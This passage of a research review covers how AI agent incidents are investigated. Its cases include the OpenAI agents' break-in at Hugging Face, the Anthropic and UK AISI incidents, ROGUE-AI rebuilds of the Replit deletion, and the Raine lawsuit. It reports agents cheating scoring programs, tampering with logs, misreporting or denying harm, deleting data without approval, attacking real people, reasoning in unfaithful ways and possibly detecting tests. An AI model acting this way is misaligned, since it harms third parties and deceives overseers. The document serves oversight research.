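By October 2026 the results were much better. *BLADE* (2026) reports average accuracy of 66.8% in naming the right agent and 57.6% in naming the right step across five sets of failures. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 72.3% and 50.0%. The test data differ, so these figures give only a rough measure of progress since 2025. In the *BLADE* comparison, a model that was simply given the whole log found the right step 52.0% of the time, so much of the improvement may come from stronger models or easier test cases. On Who&When itself, *Error-Propagation Modeling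 for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) still found every method much worse at naming the step than the agent.

Identifying the type of failure is also hard. In *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), a system designed to do this was right 42–46% of the time, roughly twice as often as a model given the log and a list of failure types.

Some newer tests have more reliable labels because researchers plant the errors themselves. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by inserting one error into a successful run and checking that the outcome changed. But planting an error can leave clues to its location. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one part of this collection, the log contained no reasoning after the planted error, so a program could find the error 99.7% of the time by picking the last step with any reasoning,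 a rule that would be useless in a real investigation.

Even correctly identifying the decisive step would not show whether the model, its memory or its setup was at fault, because the test for a decisive step changes what the agent did but not what led to it. In the pharmacy example, changing the order from 60 tablets to 30 would have prevented the harm whether the mistake came from new weights, the saved note or the altered scaffolding. To separate those causes, an investigator has to change what goes into the step and see whether the model still makes the mistake.

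Naming the responsible agent doesn't settle the cause either. In the automatically assembled teams in Who&When, all the agents ran on the same version of GPT-4o but had different prompts and tools. A benchmark may also leave out failures that have no faulty agent step. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) began with 100 failed runs and removed 12 because the agents' behaviour had not caused the failure. Those 12 might be the most useful to an integrator looking for a broken tool.

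*TRACE* (2026) comes closer to what an investigator needs, because it plants faults in the material an agent reads. In one example, an instruction file lets invoices under $50,000 skip a procurement review, although company policy sets the limit at $25,000. The agent lets a $45,000 invoice skip the review and ignores two warnings. The test records the outdated line in the file as the source of the fault, since that line is what someone has to correct. A program that looked for bad steps might instead pick the moment when the agent ignored a warning.

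### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during a cybersecurity test run by OpenAI. The agents were not a product in public use. Two people from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings.

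The evidence included about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI, each with an agent's actions and full reasoning. It also included more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them used the board and about 700 joined the attack.

The Decoder wrote that, in OpenAI's initial account, the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test. To check this motive, the investigators had an AI model label the reasons that appeared in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

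| Reason found in the transcript | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about or reaching the program that scored the test | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Getting shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The labelling model classified about 60 agents as mainly interested in the scoring program and about 30 as mainly interested in solutions or earlier attempts. METR did not have time to check the labels carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to separate.

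The reasoning also helps explain why the agents attacked another company after they had worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks. They thought the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject answers they had obtained improperly, so they kept looking for a way to get past this check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the agents' mistaken belief that it did would have been hard to infer from their actions alone.

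The test also contributed. Its creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and METR concluded that an impossible task pushes agents to search widely for ways to cheat. Ezell and colleagues would call this a contextual factor. The investigation did not cover whether training also made the agents more likely to cheat. One researcher said that OpenAI had trained them to cooperate with other agents in some cases, which might explain why they followed requests on the message board, but the investigators could not pursue this.

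They also could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it after the incident. They could read an agent's stated reason for joining the attack, but could not test whether that model would still join without the impossible task or the other agents' messages.

The choice of records also affected the findings. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. This search could miss agents that had information about the attack but took no part in it. For the final visit, OpenAI provided nearly 1,200 transcripts that mentioned the message board, including some from the earlier set. These let the investigators trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it, and they substantially revised their report.

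A log is weaker evidence if the agent it describes can alter it. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had tampered with the record of what their commands did or returned. The cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but subtler changes would have been harder to detect.

### Anthropic's search of its own transcripts

Anthropic reported on 30 July 2026 that its Claude models had gained access to other organisations' systems in three incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

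Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. In August, while gathering material for METR, it found that the search had missed another set of transcripts from tests with internet access. That set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. It first checked them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts this flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

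Broadening the search was a sensible response to having missed some of the relevant records, but finding the four known incidents again is only a modest test of it. If the search caught two-thirds of such incidents, and each had the same chance of detection, it would still find all four about one time in five. Anthropic also knew what these four looked like when it ran the second search, so it might more easily miss a different kind of incident.

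### Whether written reasoning gives the real reasons

In its July report, Anthropic said that Claude appeared to have attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation. Claude had often written this in its reasoning. After a fuller investigation, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model had said.

Anthropic was most concerned about an incident involving Claude Mythos 5. To test the model's stated belief that it was in a simulation, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly treated only 1% of the results as real. It had described 72% as part of a simulation and had not addressed the question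 for the other 27%.

So the model could recognise the evidence but usually didn't during the task. Part of the gap may be because the copies were asked directly whether each result was real, while the original model was working on something else. But that can't explain the 72%, where the model did address that question and usually reached the opposite conclusion.

Asking a model to explain itself afterwards can produce inconsistent answers. Anthropic stopped the transcript at various points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might do real harm. The model acknowledged the possibility in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when Anthropic described the answer as a private note. When it admitted some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing, and in 56% of these cases it withdrew the admission and said that the environment was certainly simulated. If the model had a settled belief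 in those cases, at least one of its two answers misreported it.

Anthropic also edited parts of the transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model then wrote more often that it might be dealing with real systems, but its actions did not change significantly. Its stated belief that it was in a simulation was therefore probably not the main reason it continued, although it mostly stopped when the evidence became unambiguous.

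Reasoning traces are still useful for detecting bad behaviour. METR (2025) found and catalogued cheating in its own evaluations by monitoring models' reasoning. But a developer can make this evidence less reliable through training. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising a model for thinking about cheating could lead it to hide the behaviour. A trace can also mislead its reader. When Anthropic ran new monitoring software on its incidents, the software missed the Mythos 5 case because it judged from the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

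An investigator can rely more on what a trace says the model received than on what it says about why the model acted. In the pharmacy example, the investigator can check the words "no earlier orders" against the tool log, which shows that the model received an empty list. The log has no entry that could confirm the model's reason for acting, so checking that reason requires a test in which it is absent.

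Anthropic also looked for the origin of this biased reasoning in its training data and in models going back to the Claude 4 series. It found examples in training runs, but they did not become more common as training went on, and it could not identify a single root cause. Anthropic had the transcripts, the models and the training records, so missing logs don't fully explain why such causes are hard to find.

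### What is lost in a summary

Outside investigators often receive a summary of the reasoning instead of the original text, and readers of their reports nearly always do. METR gave OpenAI a private report with more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked places where they were unsure of the meaning. The original text is often terse and ambiguous, and whoever paraphrases it has to choose one reading. Someone who sees only the paraphrase can't tell whether an agent was considering an action or had decided on it.

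Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied on summaries by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the material. These summaries often reflected the viewpoint of the agent in the transcript. In one case, an agent submitted malicious code with a harmless-sounding description, and the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had a second copy of the model review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated how serious the behaviour was. Another copy left a large amount of data out of an early graph, and nobody noticed for some time.

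Such errors can change an attribution. If a summary repeats an agent's excuse that it was following instructions, the person who wrote the instructions may look responsible. The remedy is to check the original text, but the investigators could do this for only a small part of the material.

They also acknowledged that wanting AI companies to keep inviting outsiders influenced some of their editing decisions. They stood by their conclusions and said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to them beyond what the report identified, though readers cannot verify this.

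Anthropic published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so others can examine how the model described the evidence and dispute the company's reading. They can't check the search of 481 million transcripts in the same way. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access to its transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, compared with six days at OpenAI.

A summary also can't be used for a replay, because running the model again from the moment before the harm requires the exact text it received.

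## Rebuilding incidents with and without the suspected cause

Outsiders seldom get the exact text an agent received before it did harm, so they can't replay the original run. They can still build a similar situation from public accounts, run agents in it several times and count how often the harm happens. They can also build a matched control that leaves out the suspected cause and see whether the harm goes away.

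Wang and colleagues at Texas A&M University used a framework called ROGUE-AI to rebuild 96 incidents with and without the suspected cause. AI agents find the incident reports, build the test situations and review them, which keeps the cost to about $3.28 per rebuild.

### The Replit deletion as a causal claim

In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted the live database of SaaStr, a community for software founders. The project was under a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything, and the user had told the agent many times not to act without permission. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. According to the public account, the cause was that the agent's development work used the same database as the live site. But a careless model or a misunderstood task could have led to the same loss, and each cause would need a different repair.

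To make the account testable, Wang and colleagues break it into five parts:

- The task, T, is to fix a bug in a demo application.
- The environment, E, is a code repository under a freeze.
- The hazard, H, is a set of software tests that use the production database.
- The action, a*, is running those tests.
- The harm, h, is the loss of production records.

The account then amounts to a claim that agents cause h more often when H is present. For a model M, the size of the effect is the difference between the harm rates with and without the hazard:

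τ_M = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)]

The account is correct for model M if the effect, τ_M, is above zero. The effect has to be measured separately for each model because a hazard that affects one may not affect another.

In the rebuild, the agent works offline on made-up data. A user reports that the search for executives is broken. According to a file in the repository, the tests and the live site share a database. The tests begin by recreating the table of executives, so an agent that fixes the search and then runs them, as most programmers would, wipes 1,206 production records. In the control, the tests create their tables in a temporary database, so running them does no damage.

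Together, five current models wiped the records in about half of the incident sessions and in none of the 15 control sessions, which is good evidence that sharing the database can cause such a loss. GPT-5.6 Luna kept the records in all 66 of its sessions, and GPT-5.6 Sol kept them in all three of its reported sessions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wiped them once in three sessions, so most of the losses must have come from Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The loss required both a shared database and a model that ran the tests without asking.

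These sessions used a simple program that passes the model's commands to a computer. Commercial coding products add their own instructions and tools, which might make an agent safer or more dangerous. Wang and colleagues therefore tested two of them, OpenAI's Codex CLI running GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6. They put both through ten rebuilds of destructive actions, three times each, with nobody watching and the approval prompts switched off. In the Replit rebuild, both stopped to ask for permission and neither wiped any records.

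Three sessions without harm are weak evidence of safety, because the 95% interval for the harm rate extends to about 56%. The test also didn't include Replit's own agent, so it doesn't show whether Replit has fixed the problem.

Another rebuild recreated an incident in which a user of Anthropic's Cowork lost documents. Apple's iCloud service had moved the documents online and left small placeholder files on the computer. The agent copied the placeholders and then deleted the originals. In the rebuild, Codex CLI and Claude Code each did the same in three sessions out of three, and lost nothing in the controls. The placeholders passed the check the user had asked for, so a more obedient agent would have made the same mistake.

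### What makes a rebuild valid

A difference between the two versions is informative only if the builder has made them properly. Wang and colleagues set five conditions.

| Condition | Requirement | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable hazard | The harm can happen in the incident version | A reckless script and a model told to be reckless both cause it |
| Harm needs the hazard | The harm can't happen in the control | The same reckless runs do no harm there |
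| Minimal difference | The two versions differ only in the hazard | Code compares their files, tools and prompts |
| Natural path | An agent doing the task normally will meet the hazard | A model from another company walks through the task |
| Fidelity to the report | Every detail comes from the report or a primary source, with neutral defaults for the gaps | A card links each detail to a sentence in the report |

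If the hazard is reachable, the harm can't happen without it, and nothing else differs between the two versions, then the difference in their harm rates is an unbiased estimate of the hazard's effect in the rebuild. The natural path and fidelity conditions concern whether the rebuild resembles the original incident. For example, someone who rebuilt the Replit incident and told the agent to hurry could still measure the effect of a shared database, but only for an agent under time pressure, which the Replit account doesn't mention.

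At the end of each session, a program inspects the files, records and messages to determine whether harm occurred. The agents' own accounts would be unreliable, since Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 18 of 49. Replit's agent had also misreported what it did.

In seven rebuilds, no control passed the comparison of files, tools and prompts, so part of the measured effect may come from a difference other than the suspected cause. In a trial of the review process, the reviewers and automatic checks rejected all 8 faulty builds but also 11 of 18 sound ones.

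GPT-5.6 Sol rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the existing versions, which revealed a more serious problem. The overall harm rates were similar, at 11 of 30 sessions for the new builds and 11 of 33 for the old. But the old and new builds gave the same result, harm or no harm, for only 6 of the 11 incidents. Some of this disagreement is probably chance, because each build had only about three incident sessions. An incident with a true harm rate of 30% would produce no harm in three sessions about a third of the time. The averages are therefore more reliable than the result for any single incident.

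### How often the harm came back

Wang and colleagues started with 253 reports of agent incidents and checked them against more detailed sources. They corrected 76 reports and found that the sources contradicted two. In one of those two, a headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

The researchers built 108 replications of 96 incidents that met their criteria. They ran each of the five models through each version three times. Depending on the model, 18% to 33% of incident sessions ended in harm, compared with at most 1% of control sessions.

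One of the clearest results came from rebuilding an incident in which an OpenAI agent accessed Australian government health portals, which led to a government investigation in September 2026. In the rebuild, agents used the browser's saved sign-in to enter a restricted area in 14 of 15 incident sessions and none of 30 control sessions.

ROGUE-AI's headline result is that it reproduced the harm in 89% of its replications. This counts a replication as a success if any model caused the harm even once, and it includes later attempts with other models and altered rebuilds. In the main runs, the five current models reproduced the harm in 57 of the 108 replications. In 32 of those, chance was unlikely to explain the gap between incident and control sessions. The 32 figure is the better guide to how many of the reported causes the experiments confirmed.

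Older or weaker models then reproduced 23 of the other 51 without any change to the rebuild, and 16 more worked after changes such as giving the agent more turns or adding a product detail the report had left out. The remaining 12 never worked, and for seven of these, the reports described the harmful command but included little about the conversation and tool results that led up to it.

A report can be correct even if a rebuild doesn't reproduce the harm. GPT-5.6 Luna deleted nothing in 33 sessions based on the OpenClaw inbox incident, but another rebuild, using a different model, produced unapproved deletions.

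A rebuild can also test one step of an incident that is too complicated to reproduce in full. METR could not rerun most of the agents involved in the Hugging Face break-in, so it relied on their records. Wang and colleagues tested how such agents might have started to cooperate, using 70 copies of Claude Haiku 4.5. Half could not finish their task because another agent had their decryption key. When a configuration file listed a shared message board, 11 of these 35 agents posted requests for help. When the same line listed a read-only site instead, none of the 70 agents posted, even though the board was still running.

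No agent that held a key opened the board in any of these experiments, which fits METR's view that impossible tasks contributed. But the copies were not the OpenAI models from the incident, and the rebuild left out the break-in, so it can't show whether those models would have attacked Hugging Face if they had been able to finish their tasks.

### Harm without an attacker

Of the 199 incidents eligible for rebuilding, 72 had done harm in real use. Only 10 of these involved an attacker, and 2 were prompt injections. In the other 62, the agent was carrying out its task and missed an ordinary danger. The most common causes were acting on the wrong target, such as the wrong database (23 incidents), and taking a major step that would normally need someone's approval (21). By contrast, 88 of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated on commercial products involved an adversary.

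An investigator should therefore not assume that somebody manipulated an agent that did something destructive. Still, 62 out of 72 is not an estimate of how often each kind of cause occurs. Wang and colleagues excluded incidents that were caused by a company's own infrastructure, involved a malicious owner, or could not be reproduced without training a model. Those exclusions remove many of the cases in which serving faults, misuse or training would be to blame. The catalogue also covers only agents that acted through tools, so it leaves out harm caused by what a chatbot told someone. Users who successfully manipulate an agent also have little reason to report it.

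### Changing one thing at a time

A matched control shows that a hazard matters but not why the agent failed to avoid it. To find out, Wang and colleagues took the 7 to 11 rebuilds that each model had failed most often and changed one element at a time. When the rebuilds were left unchanged, the models caused harm in 85% to 98% of sessions.

Adding a note about the hazard and its consequence after each tool result cut harm to 1 of 40 sessions for Sonnet 4.6 and to at most 62% for the other models. In the Replit rebuild, for instance, this was a note that the tests delete the production database. A neutral note of the same length left harm at 83% to 98%, so the interruption alone had little effect. Harm was 58% to 82% with a note that gave the fact without its consequence, and 67% to 80% with one that repeated the user's rule.

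This suggests that many agents knew the rule but didn't recognise that their next action would break it. In 164 harmful sessions with Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the agent never named the hazard before acting. In 64 of those sessions, the hazard was shown in a tool result the agent had already read.

Wang and colleagues also looked for causes in 208 individual harmful sessions. They stopped each session just before the first harmful step and had the same model choose that step again five times. They repeated this with single edits to the text, such as adding a warning, removing the user's request for the step or deleting a third party's text. An edit counted as revealing a cause if it at least halved the harm, the drop was too large to be likely by chance, and adding a neutral note did not have the same effect.

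| Result | Sessions, out of 208 |
|---|---|
| At least one edit removed the cause | 118 |
| Removing the task's request or its pressure worked | 63 |
| A warning worked at either an early or a late point | 53 |
| Repeating the user's rule worked | 32 |
| Removing an attacker's text worked | 13 |
| The harm kept recurring whatever the edit | 42 |
| The harm was a rare slip that seldom recurred | 14 |

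In 62 sessions, two or more edits each prevented the harm on their own. The harm in those sessions depended on a combination of factors, like the pharmacy's harmful replies that needed both the new model and memory. An integrator could choose whichever repair was easiest.

The 42 sessions in which the harm persisted are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agent saw the hazard and acted anyway, since even a warning immediately beforehand did not help. But single edits miss causes when either of two is enough to produce the harm, as with the pharmacy's system prompt and its note in memory. The test can also easily miss a weaker cause, because with only five repeats with the edit and five without, the 95% intervals separate only if the harm falls from five out of five to zero.

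### How much the choice of model matters

Wang and colleagues report that differences between replications explain 75% of the variation in harm rates, while differences between models explain only 2%. These figures don't show that investigators should look at the setup and ignore model updates.

The share of variation that a factor explains depends on how much the factor varied in the experiment. The rebuilds varied widely, as all five models caused harm in 18 of them and none did in 51. The models were all current. If the five models had been tested on only the Replit rebuild, differences between rebuilds would have explained none of the variation, and all of it except chance would have come from the models.

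The 2% also reflects only average performance. Two models can have the same average even if one fails on wallet transfers and the other on file deletions, and switching between them would matter a great deal to a company that handles payments. The models disagreed on 39 of the 108 replications and differed in the kinds of mistakes they made.

| Model | Harm in all incident sessions | Harm when an outside text gave instructions | Stubborn sessions, out of those retested |
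|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 18% | 7% | 0 of 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 0% | 2 of 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25% | 9% | 3 of 42 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 22% | 15 of 49 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 28% | 22 of 49 |

Replacing GPT-5.6 Luna with DeepSeek-V4-Flash in these situations, and changing nothing else, would have nearly doubled a company's harm rate. It would also have made warnings much less effective.

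The differences are larger across a wider range of models. The 23 incidents that only older or weaker models repeated include a transfer of about $441,000 from an agent's cryptocurrency wallet. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced the transfer, but none of the five current models did. If the wallet's owner had switched from a small, old model to one of those five, the switch might well have prevented the loss.

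Wang and colleagues also tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 63 of the replications. It caused harm in 12% of incident sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models on the same set. Its 95% interval runs from 9% to 18%, so it may not be better than the best of the five. But it caused no harm in five replications where at least four of the earlier models did, including the iCloud deletion. It could not attempt 30 others because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies, and a setup error removed 15 more.

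For someone investigating one product, the useful comparison is between the old and new models in that product's own setup, because a small average difference across 108 other situations can't rule out a large difference in that setup.

### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

In the Replit case, the two suspected causes were a company's setup and the model it had chosen. A similar question arose between a government tester and an AI developer in July 2026, during an evaluation rather than in public use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was running a cybersecurity challenge in which agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network.

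According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

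The institute admitted several faults in its own setup:

- It had deliberately given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and had not reconsidered this quickly enough as models became more capable.
- It had switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous cyber activity.
- In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task.
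- It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their use of the internet.
- It had no monitoring designed to follow the evaluation as it ran. General security monitoring noticed unusual traffic afterwards.

Without open internet access, the agents could not have reached the maintainer, so the access was a cause by the counterfactual definition. The model may also have been a cause, since some agents misbehaved even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%). If the faulty prompts were spread evenly between the two models, the setup alone can't explain this difference.

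Anthropic's account of the cause developed over the following weeks. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes an early statement in which the company stressed the need to discuss how to evaluate capable agents safely. By the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic also blamed the model. Discussing this incident together with its own three from July, it cited a failure of operational security and two faults in how its models behaved: motivated reasoning, which favours a convenient conclusion over the evidence, and a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task.

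On 23 October the two organisations published separate analyses. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines one transcript in depth and also looks at the other eight runs in which Mythos 5 went out of bounds. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) notes that both organisations found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they tested.

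The two organisations analysed the incident independently but shared findings as they worked. Both were involved in the incident, since one had designed the test and the other had trained the model. It is somewhat reassuring that each had already acknowledged faults on its own side, and METR is due to carry out an outside review.

### Replaying the attack with more information

During the incident, Mythos 5 wrote that the people it was targeting were simulated. If that was an honest mistake, telling it that they were real should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*.

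The researchers took the transcript of the most serious run, cut it off just before the model submitted the malicious code, and compacted it into a summary. The summary misleadingly called real people "personas", so the researchers replaced such words with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the model was on the public internet, that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, and that the maintainer was not an authorised target.

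Copies of the model continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet access generated the results of their actions, so the copies could not affect anyone. Other copies received the same summary and answered direct questions about the maintainer.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, so a lack of information can't be the main reason it continued.

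Järviniemi and colleagues think motivated reasoning is more likely. The further Mythos 5 went with the attack, the more often it said, when asked, that the maintainer was simulated. New evidence doesn't seem to explain this. Another model reviewed the tool results from the 25 runs and judged that they pointed away from a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, and towards a link in only one. Mythos 5's arguments were also often poor. For example, it treated a file for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants.

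The researchers then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack the maintainer and to undo what it had already done. Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 runs, down from all 25. The researchers found it worrying that the model ever ignored such an order, but the drop is strong evidence that a clear prohibition can prevent most of this behaviour. The institute had admitted several faults, including the lack of such a prohibition. An instruction in the original prompt might have worked better or worse than one in a summary.

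Changing the model could also prevent the attack. Claude Opus 5.5 never continued it in 225 runs with different numbers of clarifications. Five other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer Mythos 5.1, often continued in situations where they said, when asked, that this would harm real people. So both the model and the missing prohibition mattered, and fixing either could have stopped most of the attacks in the replays.

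The replays can't show how much each cause contributed to the original incident. They start when the model already has a plan of attack in its summary, so they help explain why it continued but not why it began. The researchers corrected the misleading words in every version, so they can't measure how much those words contributed. They also didn't compare the faulty task prompts with correct ones. AISI (2026) argues that a test environment should prevent harm however the model behaves. That is a good reason to fix the environment first, but a company that gives the same model internet access for ordinary work would still have to deal with the model's faults.

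### Better training or suspicion of a test

Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to see whether the incident was unusual. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone who had nothing to do with the task.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
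| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The drop from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 may not mean that the problem was repaired. The newer Claude models also raised the possibility that they were in a test of their alignment (whether they would behave as intended) much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of its runs. A model that behaves well because it treats the situation as a test may behave differently in ordinary use.

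XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. But Järviniemi and colleagues say only that they can't tell the two explanations apart. Looking only at runs where a newer model didn't mention a test would not resolve this, because a model can suspect a test without writing that down, and those runs may differ in other ways.

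Suspicion can also distort results in the opposite direction. A model that thinks nothing around it is real may do things it would avoid if it thought people could get hurt. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool results were made up, so its rate of 32% might overstate what it would do on the real internet. The researchers therefore left it out of their main analysis of the replays. But they advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour just because a model said it was in a simulation, since Mythos 5 had said the same about real people. OpenAI has found models expressing this belief in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, where the work was real.

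Practical limits can also lower a model's score. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but the main reason it gave for stopping was practical obstacles, whereas models such as Opus 5 more often stopped because they considered the attack harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5 might have scored higher with fewer obstacles. Opus 4.8's rate may also be too low, because it ran out of context in 153 of 200 runs.

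The same uncertainty affects ROGUE-AI. To check whether models recognised the incidents from public reports, Wang and colleagues showed three models how each replication began and asked which incident it came from. The models got only 12 of the 108 right, and those 12 produced harm about as often as the rest. But a model can suspect a test without knowing which incident it comes from, so Claude Sonnet 5.5's lower harm rate could reflect better judgement, greater suspicion of being tested, or both.

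When a company replays an incident to check a repair, the old model may repeat the harm while the new one doesn't. The company may have fixed the fault, or the new model may have detected that the situation was artificial. A prohibition or a limit on access is easier to verify than a change in the model. Testers can confirm that an agent has no route to the production database without knowing whether the agent detected the test.

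## Court cases and the claim that the user caused it

When someone sues over harm done by an AI system, the company may argue that the user caused the harm by getting around the safeguards. A replay can help test that claim, but a court also has to decide who is legally responsible. The best-known dispute of this kind concerns a teenager who died by suicide. Most of what the public knows about it comes from the two sides' allegations.

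### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later told it about his suicidal thoughts. He died on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, which the family's lawyers at Edelson PC filed in October, alleges that GPT-4o encouraged him, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his mother.

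The family blames GPT-4o's flattering, human-like style, its repeated invitations to keep talking, and its memory, which OpenAI had switched on by default. They allege that the memory recorded his age and that he called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline". They say the memory deepened his dependence, yet the system did not take the same stored evidence of danger into account when he made a new request.

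They also blame changes in the rules OpenAI writes for its models:

- Guidelines from 2022 told ChatGPT to refuse content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm.
- The Model Spec of 8 May 2024, published five days before GPT-4o's launch, told it to offer crisis resources but not to "change or quit the conversation".
- A revision of 12 February 2025 took self-harm off the list of disallowed content and put it under a heading about taking extra care. ChatGPT still had to avoid encouraging or enabling it.

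The family alleges that Adam's use rose after the February revision, from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. Ostrovsky (2025) reported that the October amendment changed the theory of the case from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could raise the damages.

The dates are weaker evidence than they seem. The Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and publishing a new version does not by itself change the weights or the system prompt. Adam started using ChatGPT four months after the May 2024 change, so there are no earlier chats of his to compare. He did have chats from before the February change, but his distress was growing at the time and could also have increased his use. The family reads the 2022 guidelines as a ban on any discussion of suicide, although the wording is narrower. The flattering update that OpenAI withdrew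 in April 2025 can't have contributed, because it came out two weeks after he died.

OpenAI answered in November 2025. The Star's *OpenAI says ChatGPT not to blame in teen’s death by suicide* (2025) quotes its argument that a full reading of the chats shows ChatGPT did not cause the death. OpenAI said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described serious risk factors going back several years before he used it. Futurism quotes OpenAI's misuse defence, which blames his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, OpenAI's lawyers argued that he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past warnings.

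OpenAI's terms of use prohibit users from bypassing its safeguards. According to *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*, the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

In February 2026 the Superior Court of California's *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) joined the Raines' case with 11 others and paused them all until a judge took charge. OpenAI had supported this and the Raines had opposed it. In August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers. A year after the parents sued, the court was still organising the litigation and had not decided what caused Adam's death.

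### What each side finds in the chat logs

Both sides rely on the same conversations but count different things in them. OpenAI counts the times ChatGPT pointed Adam to crisis services or people he trusted. The Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT* reports that The Washington Post (2025) found 74 warnings against suicide in account data from the parents' lawyers. The family counts 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT. The 1,275 figure is hard to interpret because a message urging someone to call a suicide helpline also mentions suicide.

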